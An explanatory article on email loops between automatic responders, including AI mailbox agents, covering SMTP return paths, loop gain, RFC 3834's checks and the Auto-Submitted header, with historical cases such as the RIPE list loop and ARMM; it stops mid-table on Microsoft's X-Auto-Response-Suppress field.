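# Mail loops between automatic responders, and how to prevent them among email and AI agents

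## How automatic replies turn into mail loops

A mail loop is a run of email that continues without anyone writing. It starts when one program's automatic reply triggers another's, or when mail servers keep sending a message back to a place it has already been. The programs at fault are mostly ordinary. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) lists out-of-office notices, change-of-address notices, virus scanners that write to the sender of an infected file, services that take requests by email, and filters that ask unknown senders to prove they are human. Moore wrote the document, usually cited as RFC 3834, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Any program that automatically sends a message because it received one is a responder, including an AI agent (a program built on a language model) that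 answers a mailbox without a person approving each reply.

### How a message travels

Email moves between computers under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Klensin (2025) describes the process in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, a revision of the 2008 standard. The IETF's status page, *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*, listed the revision as awaiting publication in spring 2026. The sender's mail program passes the message to a server, which connects to another server, gives it the addresses, and transmits the text. The receiving server may hold the recipient's mailbox, or it may be a relay that sends the message on to another server in the same way. Each of these transfers is called a hop.

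A server that has confirmed receipt of a message must deliver it or report the failure to the sender. The failure report, or bounce, is itself an automatic message, so the mail system contains automatic responders even where no user has set one up.

Every message has an envelope, which servers exchange as commands, and content, which consists of a header (From, To, Subject, Date and so on) and a body. The envelope holds the recipients' addresses and the return path, which is the one address for error reports. Servers route a message by its envelope, not by the addresses a reader sees in the header. Klensin forbids a relay to act on the header or body, except to add a line recording that it handled the message and, if its operator wishes, to check for loops.

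So a message has two sender addresses, which can differ for good reasons. *How Many From Addresses Are There*, a 2016 explainer from dmarc.org, compares them to the two addresses on a business letter, where the letterhead shows the corporate headquarters and the envelope shows the office that handles undeliverable post. A bank that emails customers about a deadline may want bounces sent to a special mailbox, so that staff can reach those customers some other way in time. According to *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009), the return address and the author's address need not have anything visibly in common. When the message arrives in a mailbox, the receiving system copies the return address into a header field called Return-Path, where a responder can find it.

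Mailing lists, which send a copy of each message to every subscriber, depend on this separation. Klensin requires the list to put its administrator's address in the return path of each copy. This does not change the header, so subscribers still see the author's name, but bounces go to someone who can remove dead addresses. Bernstein, in *Envelope information*, explains that when mail software fails to record the return path and sends bounces to the From address, they reach a subscriber who can do nothing about them. An out-of-office program that ignores the return path also sends its notices to the wrong address. The result is worse if it answers a Reply-To field (the header field that redirects replies) and that field names the list, because the notice then goes to every subscriber.

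### Three kinds of loop

Suppose Ana and Ben have both switched on holiday notices, and Ana sends Ben one last message before she leaves. Ben's responder sends Ana his notice, Ana's responder replies with hers, and Ben's responder answers that as well. This is a reply loop, in which each automatic reply is a new message that triggers the next one. Lewis reported this happening among the users of one system in *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops*, a request for help to other users of the mail server Exim.

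The fault was in the configuration Lewis posted. It checked whether the recipient was on holiday and, if so, replied from the recipient's own address without examining the incoming message. Lewis hoped to also check whether the sender had a notice switched on. That would work between two users in the same database, but an administrator can't look up whether senders outside it are on holiday.

A forwarding loop involves no replies. Suppose Ana's work account forwards to her home account, and she forgets this and sets her home account to forward to work. A colleague's message now travels back and forth between the two. It remains the same message throughout, and every server on the way adds a line to its header, so a server can stop the loop by counting the hops recorded there.

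Reply loops leave no such trail. Crocker explains that the transport system treats each posting as independent, even when it continues an earlier exchange. Every server that carries Ana's fortieth notice to Ben handles it as a new message that has made one short trip.

In a list loop, a mailing list redistributes an automatic reply, which triggers more replies to the list. Suppose Ana subscribes to a gardening list, and her responder answers list messages by writing to the list's address. The list sends her notice to all subscribers, including Ana, and her responder answers it. One faulty responder is enough to keep the loop going, because the list sends the responder's own replies back to it.

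Bounces once posed the same danger. If a failure report could not be delivered, a naive server would send another failure report about it, and the server at the other end could do the same. The SMTP standard forbids servers from sending notifications about problems in transporting notifications. Every failure report carries a null return path, an empty address that makes the report recognisable and leaves nowhere to send a reply.

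### Gain: whether a loop dies out or grows

A responder's trigger is the condition that makes it send a message. Two responders loop when each one's output meets the other's trigger. The simplest holiday notice is triggered by any message that arrives, so every reply sets it off again. Longer loops form the same way, as when A sets off B, B sets off C, and C sets off A. A loop of any length stops when one responder receives a message that doesn't meet its trigger. Ben can therefore end the loop with Ana by fixing his own responder, even if hers remains faulty.

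How fast a loop grows depends on its gain, the average number of new automatic messages that each automatic message causes. If the gain is *g*, an exchange that begins with *m* automatic messages produces about *m* × *g*ⁿ new ones in the *n*th round after that.

If the gain *g* is below 1, the exchange dies out after about *m* / (1 − *g*) messages, where *m* is the number of starting messages. For example, if responders answer nine in ten automatic messages, *g* is 0.9 and each starting message accounts for ten messages on average, including itself. If the gain is exactly 1, the exchange continues at a steady rate for as long as the programs run, and if the gain is above 1, the exchange grows.

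Ana and Ben's loop has a gain of 1. If neither responder records whom it has answered, each replies five seconds after a message arrives, and delivery is instant, then one message leaves every five seconds. The pair send 17,280 messages a day, 8,640 each. A longer delay slows the loop but doesn't stop it. With a one-hour delay, the loop produces only 24 messages a day and might go unnoticed for weeks. If Ana and Ben had written to each other at the same moment, two chains of replies would run at once and the daily total would double.

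If Ben's responder keeps a record of past replies and answers each correspondent at most once in seven days, the default that Moore recommends for such notices, the exchange stops after one notice from each side.

Mailing lists can push the gain above 1. Suppose two list members have responders that answer every list message, including their own notices, and a third member posts a question. Both responders answer, and the list delivers the two replies to both members. Each responder then answers both replies, which makes four new messages. The number doubles every round, so the tenth round produces 1,024 new messages, bringing the total since the question to 2,046. At five seconds a round, this takes 50 seconds. On a list with 500 subscribers, the tenth round alone results in 512,000 deliveries. Programmers call this type of fault "sorcerer's apprentice mode", which Moore defines as a bug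 in which one incoming message causes several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the bug again.

A partial repair can stop such a loop from growing without ending it. If both members set their responders to ignore their own notices, each notice draws one answer instead of two. The gain falls from 2 to 1, and the list receives two new messages every round indefinitely. If instead one member switches the responder off, the other responder continues to answer itself, again with a gain of 1. An administrator who sees traffic level off after a fix should check that it then falls to zero.

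### Two loops on record

The RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses across Europe and the Middle East, runs public mailing lists for its working groups. On the morning of 22 August 2022 an employee's out-of-office notice reached one of them, db-wg, and went on reaching it. González Berdasco (2022), in *Autoresponders*, a message to a neighbouring RIPE list from Spain's national computer security response team, put the number of copies at 477 and listed four mistakes in the responder's behaviour:

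- It started only after its owner had returned to work.
- It answered everything it received, however recently it had last sent a notice.
- It answered mail that came from lists.
- It answered its own notice when the list sent that back.

The late start made the notice useless, but sending it once would have harmed nobody. The loop formed when the responder replied to its own notice, which it could do only because it answered list mail. A waiting period of even one day between replies would have limited it to a single copy. The list software was not to blame, since it set the Precedence header field to "list" and the responder could have checked for that. The responder had presumably taken the list's address from the visible header, because a reply to a properly set return path would have gone to the list's administrator instead.

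The count of 477 messages fits a gain of 1, with one responder answering itself and producing the messages one after another. A loop that doubled would have passed that number in its eighth round. González Berdasco suspected that the messages followed each other quickly, because the responder and the list belonged to the same organisation and delivery would have taken little time. At five seconds a round, 477 messages would take about 40 minutes. The responder's owner apologised to the list that afternoon. Davies (2022), in *Apologies for spam*, added that the copies were gone from the archive, so González Berdasco's message is the main record of the number.

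Nearly thirty years earlier, a program had done much the same on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups separate from email. Richard Depew wrote ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to cancel posts from anonymous-posting sites. It cancelled a post by sending a control message, and according to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, its test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. ARMM responded to its own output, and the group news.admin.policy received more than 200 messages. The Jargon File dates this to the night of 30 March 1993, while Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* gives 31 March. Skirvin's *Cancel Messages* (2009) attributes the accident to a spelling error and reports that it went on for several hours before the program was turned off.

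ARMM's messages also grew longer as the chain went on. Each message added text to the subject line, the identifier and other header fields of the one before, until a single header filled several screens. When every message in a chain adds the same amount, the total amount of added text grows with the square of the chain's length, so 200 messages contain 20,100 such additions. The Jargon File reports that the flood crashed at least one mail system. Responders that quote the message they answer carry the same risk, even at a gain of 1.

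### Why a price does not stop a loop

Sending one more email costs the sender almost nothing, and most of the burden falls on the people and machines that receive it. For deliberate junk mail, Digital Trends' *Why junk email is spam* puts the senders' yearly income at about $200 million and the cost to American consumers and businesses at around $20 billion. These figures are rough, but the cost is about a hundred times the income. A small charge per message would therefore seem to discourage waste of every kind.

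A charge might discourage a junk mailer, who has a profit to calculate, but it wouldn't prevent a loop, because an out-of-office program doesn't compare the cost of a reply with its value. Nobody at the RIPE NCC decided that the 477th copy was worth sending. The owner would learn of the charge from the bill. Some people did pay for ARMM's messages, because their Usenet feeds came over lines with usage charges, but the charges only annoyed them. The cascade ended when somebody switched the program off.

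A prepaid balance would end a loop once the money ran out, because the program would refuse to send more. An operator can set a similar limit in messages, without charging anyone, and can make it much tighter. A balance large enough for a month of ordinary correspondence would pay for a great many holiday notices, while a responder limited to answering the same person once a week would send only one that week. The stopping rule has to be in the software, and it does the most good when applied before the first reply goes out.

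## Deciding whether to answer a message

A responder can avoid most loops by checking each incoming message and not replying if it appears to come from another program or a mailing list. Moore says a responder must not blindly answer every message. Which messages a responder should ignore depends on its purpose.

### Service, personal and group responders

A service responder has its own address and provides a service, such as returning a requested file, to anyone who writes there. A personal responder, such as the one that sends Ana's holiday notice, replies on behalf of one person, who sets its rules. A group responder, such as a company's virus scanner, replies on behalf of many people under a single set of rules.

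People who write to a service address want an automatic reply, and they may want one that only a program can read. In *Email "autoresponder"*, Haverty (2010) recalled a user of MIT's mail system in the mid-1970s who set up a "compiler mailbox". The user emailed source code to it and got back the compiled program. Some services exist to take requests from other programs, so they would be useless if they refused all automatic mail. People who write to Ana expect to reach Ana herself, so Moore wants personal responders to assume a human reader and to keep their replies short and in plain text.

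Moore also advises service responders not to answer extremely malformed requests. The stated purpose is to avoid answering spam and some kinds of attack, but the rule also prevents loops. For example, if a service that compiles emailed source code answers a holiday notice with an error message, and the holiday responder replies, the two can keep answering each other indefinitely. The service can prevent this by ignoring any message that doesn't contain source code.

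Moore's definition of a personal responder includes a program that reads the mail for one address, classifies it and replies accordingly. An AI agent that manages Ana's mailbox fits this definition. An agent on a company's support address is closer to a service responder. Unlike the compiler mailbox, it accepts ordinary prose, so it can treat a holiday notice as a message to answer.

### The checklist

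IETF standards grade their rules with capitalised words. MUST NOT is an absolute ban, SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for a good reason, and MAY leaves the choice to the implementer. In those terms, a responder stays silent if any of these is true:

1. The message has an Auto-Submitted field with a value other than "no" (SHOULD NOT reply).
2. The return path is null, so that a reply would have no destination (MUST NOT reply).
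3. The return path looks like the address of a mail daemon or list manager, such as MAILER-DAEMON, owner-gardening or gardening-request (MAY refuse).
4. The header contains a field whose name begins with "List-", or a Precedence field with a value such as "list" (MAY refuse).
5. The reply would be an absence notice, and the recipient's own address is missing from the To, Cc and Bcc fields and from their "Resent-" equivalents (SHOULD NOT reply).

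A message that fails any of these five checks gets no reply, so their order doesn't change the outcome. All five should run before the responder uses its record of past replies, however. Otherwise a message that the responder ignores could use up its sender's one notice for the week. NetBSD's *History log of /src/usr.bin/vacation/vacation.c* describes a related bug in that operating system's version of *vacation*, the traditional Unix out-of-office program. Until a fix in April 2004, if the first message to arrive was unsuitable for a reply, the program created an empty record file and then failed on later messages.

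The Auto-Submitted field is the most direct evidence that a message is automatic, because the sending program adds it to say so. Checking the field stops a reply loop if the other responder labels its replies, and a list loop if the list leaves the label in place. Microsoft's mail products use their own field, X-Auto-Response-Suppress. Tournoij (2015), a programmer who wrote a detector for automatic mail, recommends not replying if that field contains "DR", "AutoReply" or "All".

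Some programs add the Auto-Submitted label to their replies but don't check for it on incoming mail. NetBSD's *vacation* began labelling its notices in August 2006 but didn't check for the label until April 2023. Until then, two copies replying to each other had to rely on their other tests and their records of past replies to avoid a loop.

A null return path identifies bounces, so the second test stops loops between a responder and a mail server that reports failures. It also stops reply loops with any responder that sends its notices with a null return path, but it doesn't catch notices with an ordinary one. Moore's ban covers only replies whose destination would be null, and a service responder may write to the From address instead of the return path, so a helpdesk that does this could answer a bounce without breaking the rule. It should not answer any message with a null return path,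 whichever address it replies to.

Checking the sender against names typical of daemons and list managers catches bounces sent without the null return path, and list mail that lacks other marks. According to its manual page, *vacation* (2013), the responder that comes with the Sendmail mail server ignores senders such as Postmaster and MAILER-DAEMON, and addresses that begin with "owner-" or end in "-request", "-relay" or "-owner". These patterns miss list managers that name their addresses differently. WBrown (2006), in *Gary McLean/UK/INSTINET is out of the office*, complained that a responder on IBM's Lotus Domino mail server seemed not to avoid addresses ending in "-bounces", which Sendmail's patterns also miss. Tournoij adds addresses that begin with "noreply" and sender names such as "Mail Delivery Subsystem", because many failure reports carry no clearer sign.

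List software usually adds fields such as List-Id, which identifies the list. Many lists also set Precedence, an older field that no standard defines. A responder can prevent list loops, such as the one at the RIPE NCC, by checking for these fields and not answering messages that have them. This check fails if the list sets neither field. In December 1998, a vacation program answered a message from the users' list of Mailman, a program for running mailing lists. Ken (1998) proposed that Mailman add a Precedence field to any message without one.

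A Precedence header also fails to prevent a reply if the responder doesn't check it. At Christmas 2003, responders answered mail from the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) list, and a subscriber suspected that lists no longer set a useful Precedence value. Welty (2003), in *Out of office/vacation messages*, pointed out that NANOG's messages carried "Precedence: bulk".

The test for the recipient's own address covers lists that set no special fields. A list message is normally addressed to the list, so Ana's address doesn't appear in it. But if someone replies to both Ana and the list, the list's copy names her and passes the test. Careless matching also lets list mail through. According to UC Berkeley's *vacation* (1988), an earlier manual page for the program, the user's login name only had to be a substring of the To or Cc field. The page's example user is "eric", which is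 part of "frederick", so list mail that named Frederick could have set off Eric's notice.

This test also withholds replies from some real correspondents. Partan (1998), in *AUTORESPONDERS*, recommended it to NANOG's subscribers after one of them objected that it would treat everyone who used Bcc as a mailing list. Partan did not want to send notices to those people either. Moore reports that the test works well in practice, perhaps because people rarely use Bcc.

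A forgotten address probably causes more trouble. If Ana's old work account forwards to her current one and her responder knows only the current address, people who write to the old one won't hear that she is away. Moore therefore wants users to be able to give the responder all their addresses. Sendmail's version has an option for this, and another that switches the test off. The manual page warns that switching it off makes the program answer mailing lists, which may get the user removed from them.

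### The model program on three messages

Moore illustrates the rules with a sample vacation program, which is not a binding part of the standard. Suppose Ana runs it while she is away. Carla writes to her, the gardening list delivers a member's question, and Ben's responder answers the last message Ana sent before leaving. The program also does not answer messages that look like spam or contain a virus, but none of these three does.

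| What the program checks | Carla's message | The list's message | Ben's holiday notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Submitted field | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Return path | Carla's address | The list manager's address | Null |
| Precedence field | Absent | "list" | Absent |
| Ana's address in To or Cc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice sent to this address in the past 7 days | No | No | No |
| Result | Reply | Silence | Silence |

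The list's message and Ben's notice each fail two tests, so Ana's program would still not answer either one if it lacked one of its marks. If Ben's responder is an old one that sets neither a label nor a null return path, his notice passes every test. Ana's program then answers it once, and its record of past replies keeps it from answering again.

The model program checks Precedence but not the List- fields, so the list's message could also get through with different header fields. Suppose the list sets only List-Id, and a member replies to Ana and the list together. Ana receives one copy directly and another through the list, and both name her as a recipient. Her program sends a notice to the member and, unless it recognises the list manager's address, another to the manager. The other subscribers see neither notice, because the program replies to the return path.

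The model is stricter than Moore's general rule in one respect. It does not answer any message with an Auto-Submitted field, even if the value is "no", which marks a message as written by a person. Sendmail's version follows the general rule and answers messages marked "no". OpenBSD, another Unix-like system, changed its version in February 2007 to allow for that value.

### How *vacation* came by its tests

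The need for such tests was clear by about 1976. Haverty had written the MIT mail program that let users attach their own programs to incoming mail, and within minutes of the announcement someone had built an out-of-office responder. One Friday several people switched on their responders and left for a week. One of them also emailed the whole group to say they would be away. Another person's responder replied to everybody, the remaining responders replied to that message, and soon the machine's processor was fully loaded and its disk was filling up. With four people away, each notice would have reached three other responders, a gain of 3.

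In *Email "autoresponder" origins*, Crocker (2010) remembered having a responder in his own mail software by the late 1970s and was sure that others had come earlier. The Berkeley program dates from the early 1980s. According to a comment in the source code of Allman's *Vacation* (1983), the program avoids replying too often, to prevent "I am on vacation" loops. By 1985, UC Berkeley's *vacation* sent each person one notice a week and ignored messages from addresses containing "-REQUEST@" and messages with a Precedence of "bulk" or "junk". The 1988 version added the test for the recipient's own address and the names of common mail daemons. The program thus had early forms of tests 3, 4 and 5 sixteen years before Moore's standard.

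Precedence had uses besides stopping automatic replies. Von Rospach (2002), in *Replybot change proposed*, quoted the definitions in Sendmail's operations manual, which most other software borrowed. They give each value a number that sets the message's priority: 100 for "special-delivery", 0 for "first-class", −30 for "list", −60 for "bulk" and −100 for "junk". If a message with a negative number couldn't be delivered, Sendmail didn't return its body, and older versions sent no error report at all.

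These uses could conflict. If a list owner marked mail "bulk", the Berkeley program didn't reply, but mail servers running an old Sendmail discarded the error reports meant for the owner. The manual recommended "list" instead, which old versions didn't recognise, so they treated the message as ordinary mail. That preserved the error reports, but neither the 1985 nor the 1988 *vacation* manual includes "list" among the values that stopped a notice.

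Palme's *Internet Message Headers* (1997) called the field "non-standard, controversial, discouraged", but noted that people used it to control automatic replies and stop mailing-list loops. Keith's *too many "Out of Office AutoReply"* (2001) counted at least five uses of it among mail packages and said that nobody had ever considered it enough to recognise automatic mail. For these reasons, Moore kept it as an optional check and recommended no particular behaviour.

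Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, announced the standard to NANOG as a reference for anyone who liked to send "gentle reminders" to subscribers whose automatic responders answered the list. Software followed more slowly. OpenBSD's *vacation* began using the Auto-Submitted label in August 2006, two years after the standard was published, and began checking for List-Id in February 2007.

### Helpdesk loops that pass every test

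Helpdesk software usually acknowledges each new request and puts a case number in the subject line so that it can file later replies under the same case. *Loop scenario* (Bhupesh, 2017) describes how this went wrong on ServiceNow, a widely used helpdesk system. A customer had set a rule in Microsoft Outlook to answer incoming mail automatically. The rule sent a new message, with a subject and text the customer had written in advance, rather than a normal reply.

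When the helpdesk emailed this customer, the rule's reply arrived without the case number. The helpdesk treated it as a new request, opened a new case and sent a notification, which set off the rule again. Each round also left a case for staff to close.

Another user pointed Bhupesh to a setting that makes ServiceNow ignore mail with certain header values, which by default include "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied". This ends the loop only if the messages the rule sends carry that header. The user believed that most mail servers added such a header and suggested a test, but the discussion ends without a result.

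Grubb, in *Autoreply Wars*, an undated exchange among users of the helpdesk program RT, reported the same fault with a change-of-address responder. The responder answered each acknowledgement from RT with a completely new message, which RT then acknowledged as well. The fault was still occurring in July 2025, when JHarlowe (2025), in *autoresponder emails from customers creating ticket loops*, described the customer-service platform Intercom and customers' own support systems as "locked in an auto response battle". JHarlowe had already switched on an option meant to send customers' automatic mail to spam.

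A more experienced Intercom user guessed that Intercom put its conversation identifier in the message header and that the customers' systems dropped it when they replied. Further advice helped JHarlowe but didn't end the loops. JHarlowe wanted a way to ignore mail with chosen headers, which would have let the company apply the Auto-Submitted test itself.

A rule of one acknowledgement per case would have made no difference in any of the three loops, because every message opened a new case. A hundred acknowledgements to the same customer would still have followed the rule. A limit works here only if it counts replies to an address across all cases.

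### Wanted mail that the tests silence

Stricter tests catch more unlabelled automatic replies, but they also block answers that people are waiting for. Suppose a visitor types a question into the contact form on a garden centre's website. A program on the web server mails the question to the shop, and the shop's responder normally confirms that it has arrived. If the program labels its mail as automatic, a responder that ignores such mail won't send the visitor a confirmation, even though a person wrote the question.

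The web program's author may have had good reason to add the label. For example, one user asked the developers of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, to label its outgoing messages so that vacation notices would stop going to the web server's address.

Guessing from the sending software whether a message is automatic is riskier than relying on labels. Tournoij treats a message as automatic if its X-Mailer field, which names the program that sent it, begins with "PHP", the language in which many websites are written. Tournoij found this test about as reliable as looking for the text ".JavaMail." in the message identifier, which appeared in only about five ordinary messages out of 50,000, against thousands of automatic ones such as newsletters and order confirmations. But these figures come from personal and company archives. If all the garden centre's enquiries arrive through a PHP form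 that adds this X-Mailer value, the test will wrongly treat them all as automatic.

A helpdesk can reduce the damage by deciding separately whether to accept a message and whether to answer it. If it opens a case for a doubtful message but sends no acknowledgement, a customer's holiday notice creates one unnecessary case and the exchange ends there. Discarding doubtful messages would end the loop equally well, but staff would never see the real enquiries among them.

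The label's value can help too, because "auto-replied" marks an automatic reply and "auto-generated" marks an automatic message that isn't a reply, such as a nightly report. The ServiceNow default that Bhupesh's adviser described ignores only messages labelled "auto-replied", so an alert from a monitoring program can still open a case.

### How many responders follow the rules

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many automatic responders apply the usual tests and label their replies. Tournoij ran a detector over about 100,000 messages and found that some mail systems used none of the well-defined labels, but did not say how many. The other evidence is complaints. In the 2006 discussion of Domino, one participant thought that very few responders besides Sendmail's did both. A contributor to Grubb's discussion wrote that far too many neither set nor honoured "Precedence: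 bulk". These impressions are old and probably too gloomy, because people tend to write such messages just after meeting a bad responder.

A mail archive could show what share of automatic replies carry a label, but not how many responders follow one, because a responder that doesn't reply leaves no message to count. Measuring that would require sending labelled and unlabelled messages to mailboxes with active responders and comparing the replies. Tournoij expected even a careful detector to miss some programs, and therefore also limited how often the responder would answer any one address.

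## Marking an automatic reply and choosing where to send it

The tests in the checklist work only on messages that carry the right marks. A responder that applies all five can still help start a loop if its own replies look like ordinary messages, because other responders can't identify them as automatic. To make its replies safe, a responder needs to label them, choose carefully where to send them and keep them short.

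### A complete reply

Suppose Carla writes to Ana on a Monday morning about a seed order. A responder that follows Moore's recommendations could send this notice:

```
Envelope
  MAIL FROM:<>
  RCPT TO:<carla@example.net> NOTIFY=NEVER

Header
  From: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
  To: carla@example.net
  Date: Mon, 6 Jul 2026 09:14:05 +0200
  Message-ID: <a81c@example.org>
  Subject: Auto: Away from my mail
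  In-Reply-To: <7f31@example.net>
  References: <7f31@example.net>
  Auto-Submitted: auto-replied

Body
  I am away until 20 July and will answer when I return.
  This notice concerns your message "Seed order" of 6 July.
```

The MAIL FROM line gives the return path, and the empty brackets make it null. NOTIFY=NEVER is a request that mail servers not send reports about the notice's delivery. It is only a backup, because many servers don't support it. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) notes that such requests never came into wide use.

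The From field names Ana so that anyone who receives the notice by mistake can ask her to fix the problem. Moore wants a service responder to give its maintainer's address. In-Reply-To and References contain the identifier of Carla's message, which lets her mail program show the notice beside it. "Auto:" in the subject is for human readers. Software shouldn't rely on it, since mail programs may translate it, as some do with "Re:". A responder may also add a Precedence field to discourage replies from programs older than the standard.

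### The Auto-Submitted field

Without its optional spaces and comments, the field has this form:

```
Auto-Submitted: keyword [; parameter] [; parameter] ...
```

A message may contain only one such field. Moore defines three keywords:

| Keyword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no | A person sent the message | A letter from Carla |
| auto-generated | A program sent the message, but not in response to another message | A nightly backup report |
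| auto-replied | A program sent the message in direct response to another | Ana's holiday notice |

A bounce responds to a message, so it may carry "auto-replied" but never "auto-generated". Sendmail used the wrong keyword for its bounces until version 8.12, according to Safari Books Online's *Auto-Submitted*. Sendmail also adds the reason in a comment, as in "auto-replied (failure)", which a responder would fail to recognise if it compared the whole value with "auto-replied". A responder should read only the keyword, ignoring comments, parameters and capitalisation, and treat any unfamiliar keyword as a sign of automatic mail.

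Jacob Palme of Stockholm University wrote the drafts on which Moore based the field. *The Auto-Submitted and Expires Headers in E-mail* (Palme, 1999) gives examples that settle some doubtful cases. If a person fills in a web form and a program mails the contents, the message counts as the person's own. Under this rule, the garden centre's contact form should send enquiries without an automatic label, and the shop's responder could then confirm them. Palme also wanted mailing lists and forwarding programs to keep any label already on a message.

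A missing Auto-Submitted field is weaker evidence than "no" that a person sent the message, because the sender may be a responder that doesn't label its mail. IANA's *Auto-Submitted Header Field Keywords* (2008), the official register of permitted values, treats the two as equivalent. Palme's advice to assume nothing from the field's absence is safer.

### Why the reply goes to the return path

Ana's responder copies Carla's address from the Return-Path field of Carla's message. A responder that runs before the message reaches the mailbox can take the same address from the envelope. For personal and group responders, Moore advises against using any other address, even if the Return-Path field is missing. A missing field means the mail server is misconfigured, and Moore would rather the administrator fix it than have responders substitute another address.

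Only the return path exists to receive automatic messages that the sender didn't ask for. The other addresses in the header serve different purposes. People set Reply-To to guide other people. A gardener asking for planting advice might set it to the gardening list so that everyone there can see the suggestions, but a holiday responder that used that address would send the whole list a notice that doesn't belong there. The From field may name several authors, while an automatic reply should go to one address. The Sender field identifies whoever sent the message, but its address might not accept replies.

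A service responder may also send its reply to the From address, or to an address given in the request, if its documentation explains exactly how it chooses the address. It should still avoid the Reply-To address.

### One recipient and little quotation

If every responder sends at most one reply per incoming message, to one person's mailbox, the gain can't rise above 1. In the MIT loop of the 1970s, a responder broke the one-recipient limit by replying to everybody on a group message. A reply to a list's address also breaks it, even though the To field contains only one entry.

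A single message can also reach several responders at the same site. Templeton's *Autresponse Standards* recommends that they send only one response between them. Otherwise, someone could put a victim's address in the return path and send one message to fifty mailboxes, and the victim would receive fifty notices.

Forged return paths are also the main reason an automatic reply should quote little of the original message. If Ana's responder returned every message in full, a spammer could write an advertisement with Carla's address as the return path, and Ana's server would send it to Carla under Ana's name. Moore therefore advises against returning attachments or much of the original text. The model vacation program includes only the main header fields and a few lines. Short quotations also prevent the growth in message size that made ARMM's output troublesome.

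Templeton would also copy into the reply the original message's Received lines, which record the servers it passed through. If Carla receives a notice about a message she never sent, these lines can help her administrator find where that message came from. Her server can also compare the notice's In-Reply-To identifier with the identifiers of messages she has sent, and set the notice aside if none matches.

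### A reply to a dead address

Suppose Carla closes her account just after writing to Ana. The notice then takes this course:

1. Ana's server contacts Carla's server and offers it the notice, giving a null return path and Carla's address.
2. Carla's server refuses the notice because the mailbox no longer exists.
3. Ana's server would normally report the failure to the return path. There is no address there, so it sends nothing.

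If Carla's server accepts the notice and later finds that the mailbox doesn't exist, it has no address to send a failure report to either. In both cases the notice is the only automatic message sent.

Suppose the notice gives Ana's own address as its return path. When the notice can't be delivered, a bounce goes to Ana. If her mailbox is full, the bounce fails too, but it has a null return path, so the exchange ends after two automatic messages. Without the null return path, the two servers could keep sending each other failure reports.

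A null return path on the notice also protects Ana from a fault in her own responder. Suppose the responder answers each bounce by writing to the bounce's From address, which can't receive mail. With an ordinary return path, each answer would fail and produce another bounce for the responder to answer. A null return path prevents that new bounce, so the loop ends after the first answer.

This protection works only if every server on the way leaves the return path empty. L-Soft's *4.16 Can "MAIL FROM:&lt;&gt;" on admin mail be changed?* quotes the SMTP standard's advice that automated mail processors should not fill in a null return path when they forward a message. If a forwarding program inserts its own address, a failure report can come back to that program, which may then forward it to the same dead mailbox.

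A Sendmail page quotes the original SMTP specification, published in 1982, which suggested a null return path as one way to prevent loops in error reports. The page also quotes a later requirement that all servers support null return paths.

Moore permits a null return path on automatic replies but doesn't require one. Arnt (2008), in *Re*, a message to the IETF's SMTP mailing list, disagreed with engineers who thought that only a few officially listed types of message could use one. Arnt said that the standard then in force listed some types without forbidding others, and that later documents, including Moore's, had added more. A responder may instead use a special return address that never sends automatic replies. This stops a loop equally well and lets the operator see which replies failed.

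### From X.400 to RFC 3834

Moore traces the label to X.400, a family of international email standards that included a mark for automatically submitted messages. Gateways between X.400 and internet mail translated this mark into an "Autosubmitted" field, without a hyphen. The two names still caused confusion years later. *Re: Auto-Submitted and Autosubmitted* (2008), a reply on the same SMTP list, explained that the unhyphenated field copies an X.400 attribute and has no well-defined meaning in internet email.

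*Additional RFC 822 heading attributes* (Palme, 1995) proposed the hyphenated "Auto-Submitted" field for general use. The draft included the three keywords that were later kept and a fourth, "auto-forwarded". It already barred vacation programs from answering messages marked "auto-replied". For messages without the field, it called for other defences, such as a null return path on the responders' own mail.

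*The auto-submitted e-mail header fields* (Palme, 1997) then dropped the "auto-forwarded" keyword from the label and added an "inter-application" keyword with a reply counter. The changes proved controversial, and by July 1997 an IETF draft had moved loop control into a separate experimental proposal so that the simple label could proceed without it. Palme last revised that proposal, *Loop control for the Auto-Submitted e-mail header*, in March 1998, and it expired without becoming a standard.

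The 1999 draft kept one smaller aid, an optional parameter called "increment", which gave the number of seconds since the sender had last produced a similar automatic message for any recipient. A weather service that sent a report every six hours would write "increment=21600". If the number fell to 5, a recipient could suspect a loop after seeing only one message.

According to Moore, Palme's draft passed the IETF's final call for comments without significant objections, then stalled while people tried to resolve minor ones. In 2004, Moore adopted a slightly simplified version that left out "increment". He admitted copying some of the text outright.

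### What has changed since 2004

The only extension came five years later, when *Sieve Notification Mechanism* (Leiba and Haardt, 2009), usually cited as RFC 5436, added a fourth keyword, "auto-notified". Sieve is a language in which users write rules for sorting their mail, and a rule can send a notification when a certain message arrives, for instance to the user's phone. The RFC defines how to send such notifications by email and requires the keyword on them.

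The new keyword must come with at least one of two parameters. "Owner-email" gives an address for the person whose rule sent the notification, while "owner-token" gives a code that only that person's mail provider can interpret. If a forgotten rule keeps sending notifications to a stranger, the stranger can complain to the provider, which can find the rule and switch it off. This was a practical improvement on Moore's label, which only identifies a message as automatic.

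Leiba and Haardt also handled the return path differently. A user may want to know about a bounce, so the two require software to let a message with a null return path trigger a notification. The notification must then have a null return path too, so that it doesn't produce another bounce if it can't be delivered.

Their document also set up IANA's register of keywords and made additions easier by requiring only a published specification, whereas Moore had required the IETF's agreement for each new keyword. Nobody has used the easier procedure, and in November 2026 the register still contained four keywords and had last been updated on 2 February 2009. It has none of the separate classes Templeton had suggested for errors, warnings and requests for confirmation, and no keyword that distinguishes an AI agent from a holiday notice. The IETF's status page for Moore's standard lists RFC 5436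 as the only document that updates it. The guidance by Klensin and Murchison, which was awaiting publication in late 2026, has no section on automatic replies.

### Microsoft's X-Auto-Response-Suppress

Microsoft's field works differently from Auto-Submitted. It lists the kinds of automatic response that the sender doesn't want, and a person's message can carry it as well as a program's. Microsoft's *2.1.3.2.20 Auto Response Suppress* defines these values:

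| Value | Responses to suppress |
|---|---|
| DR | Reports of successful delivery |
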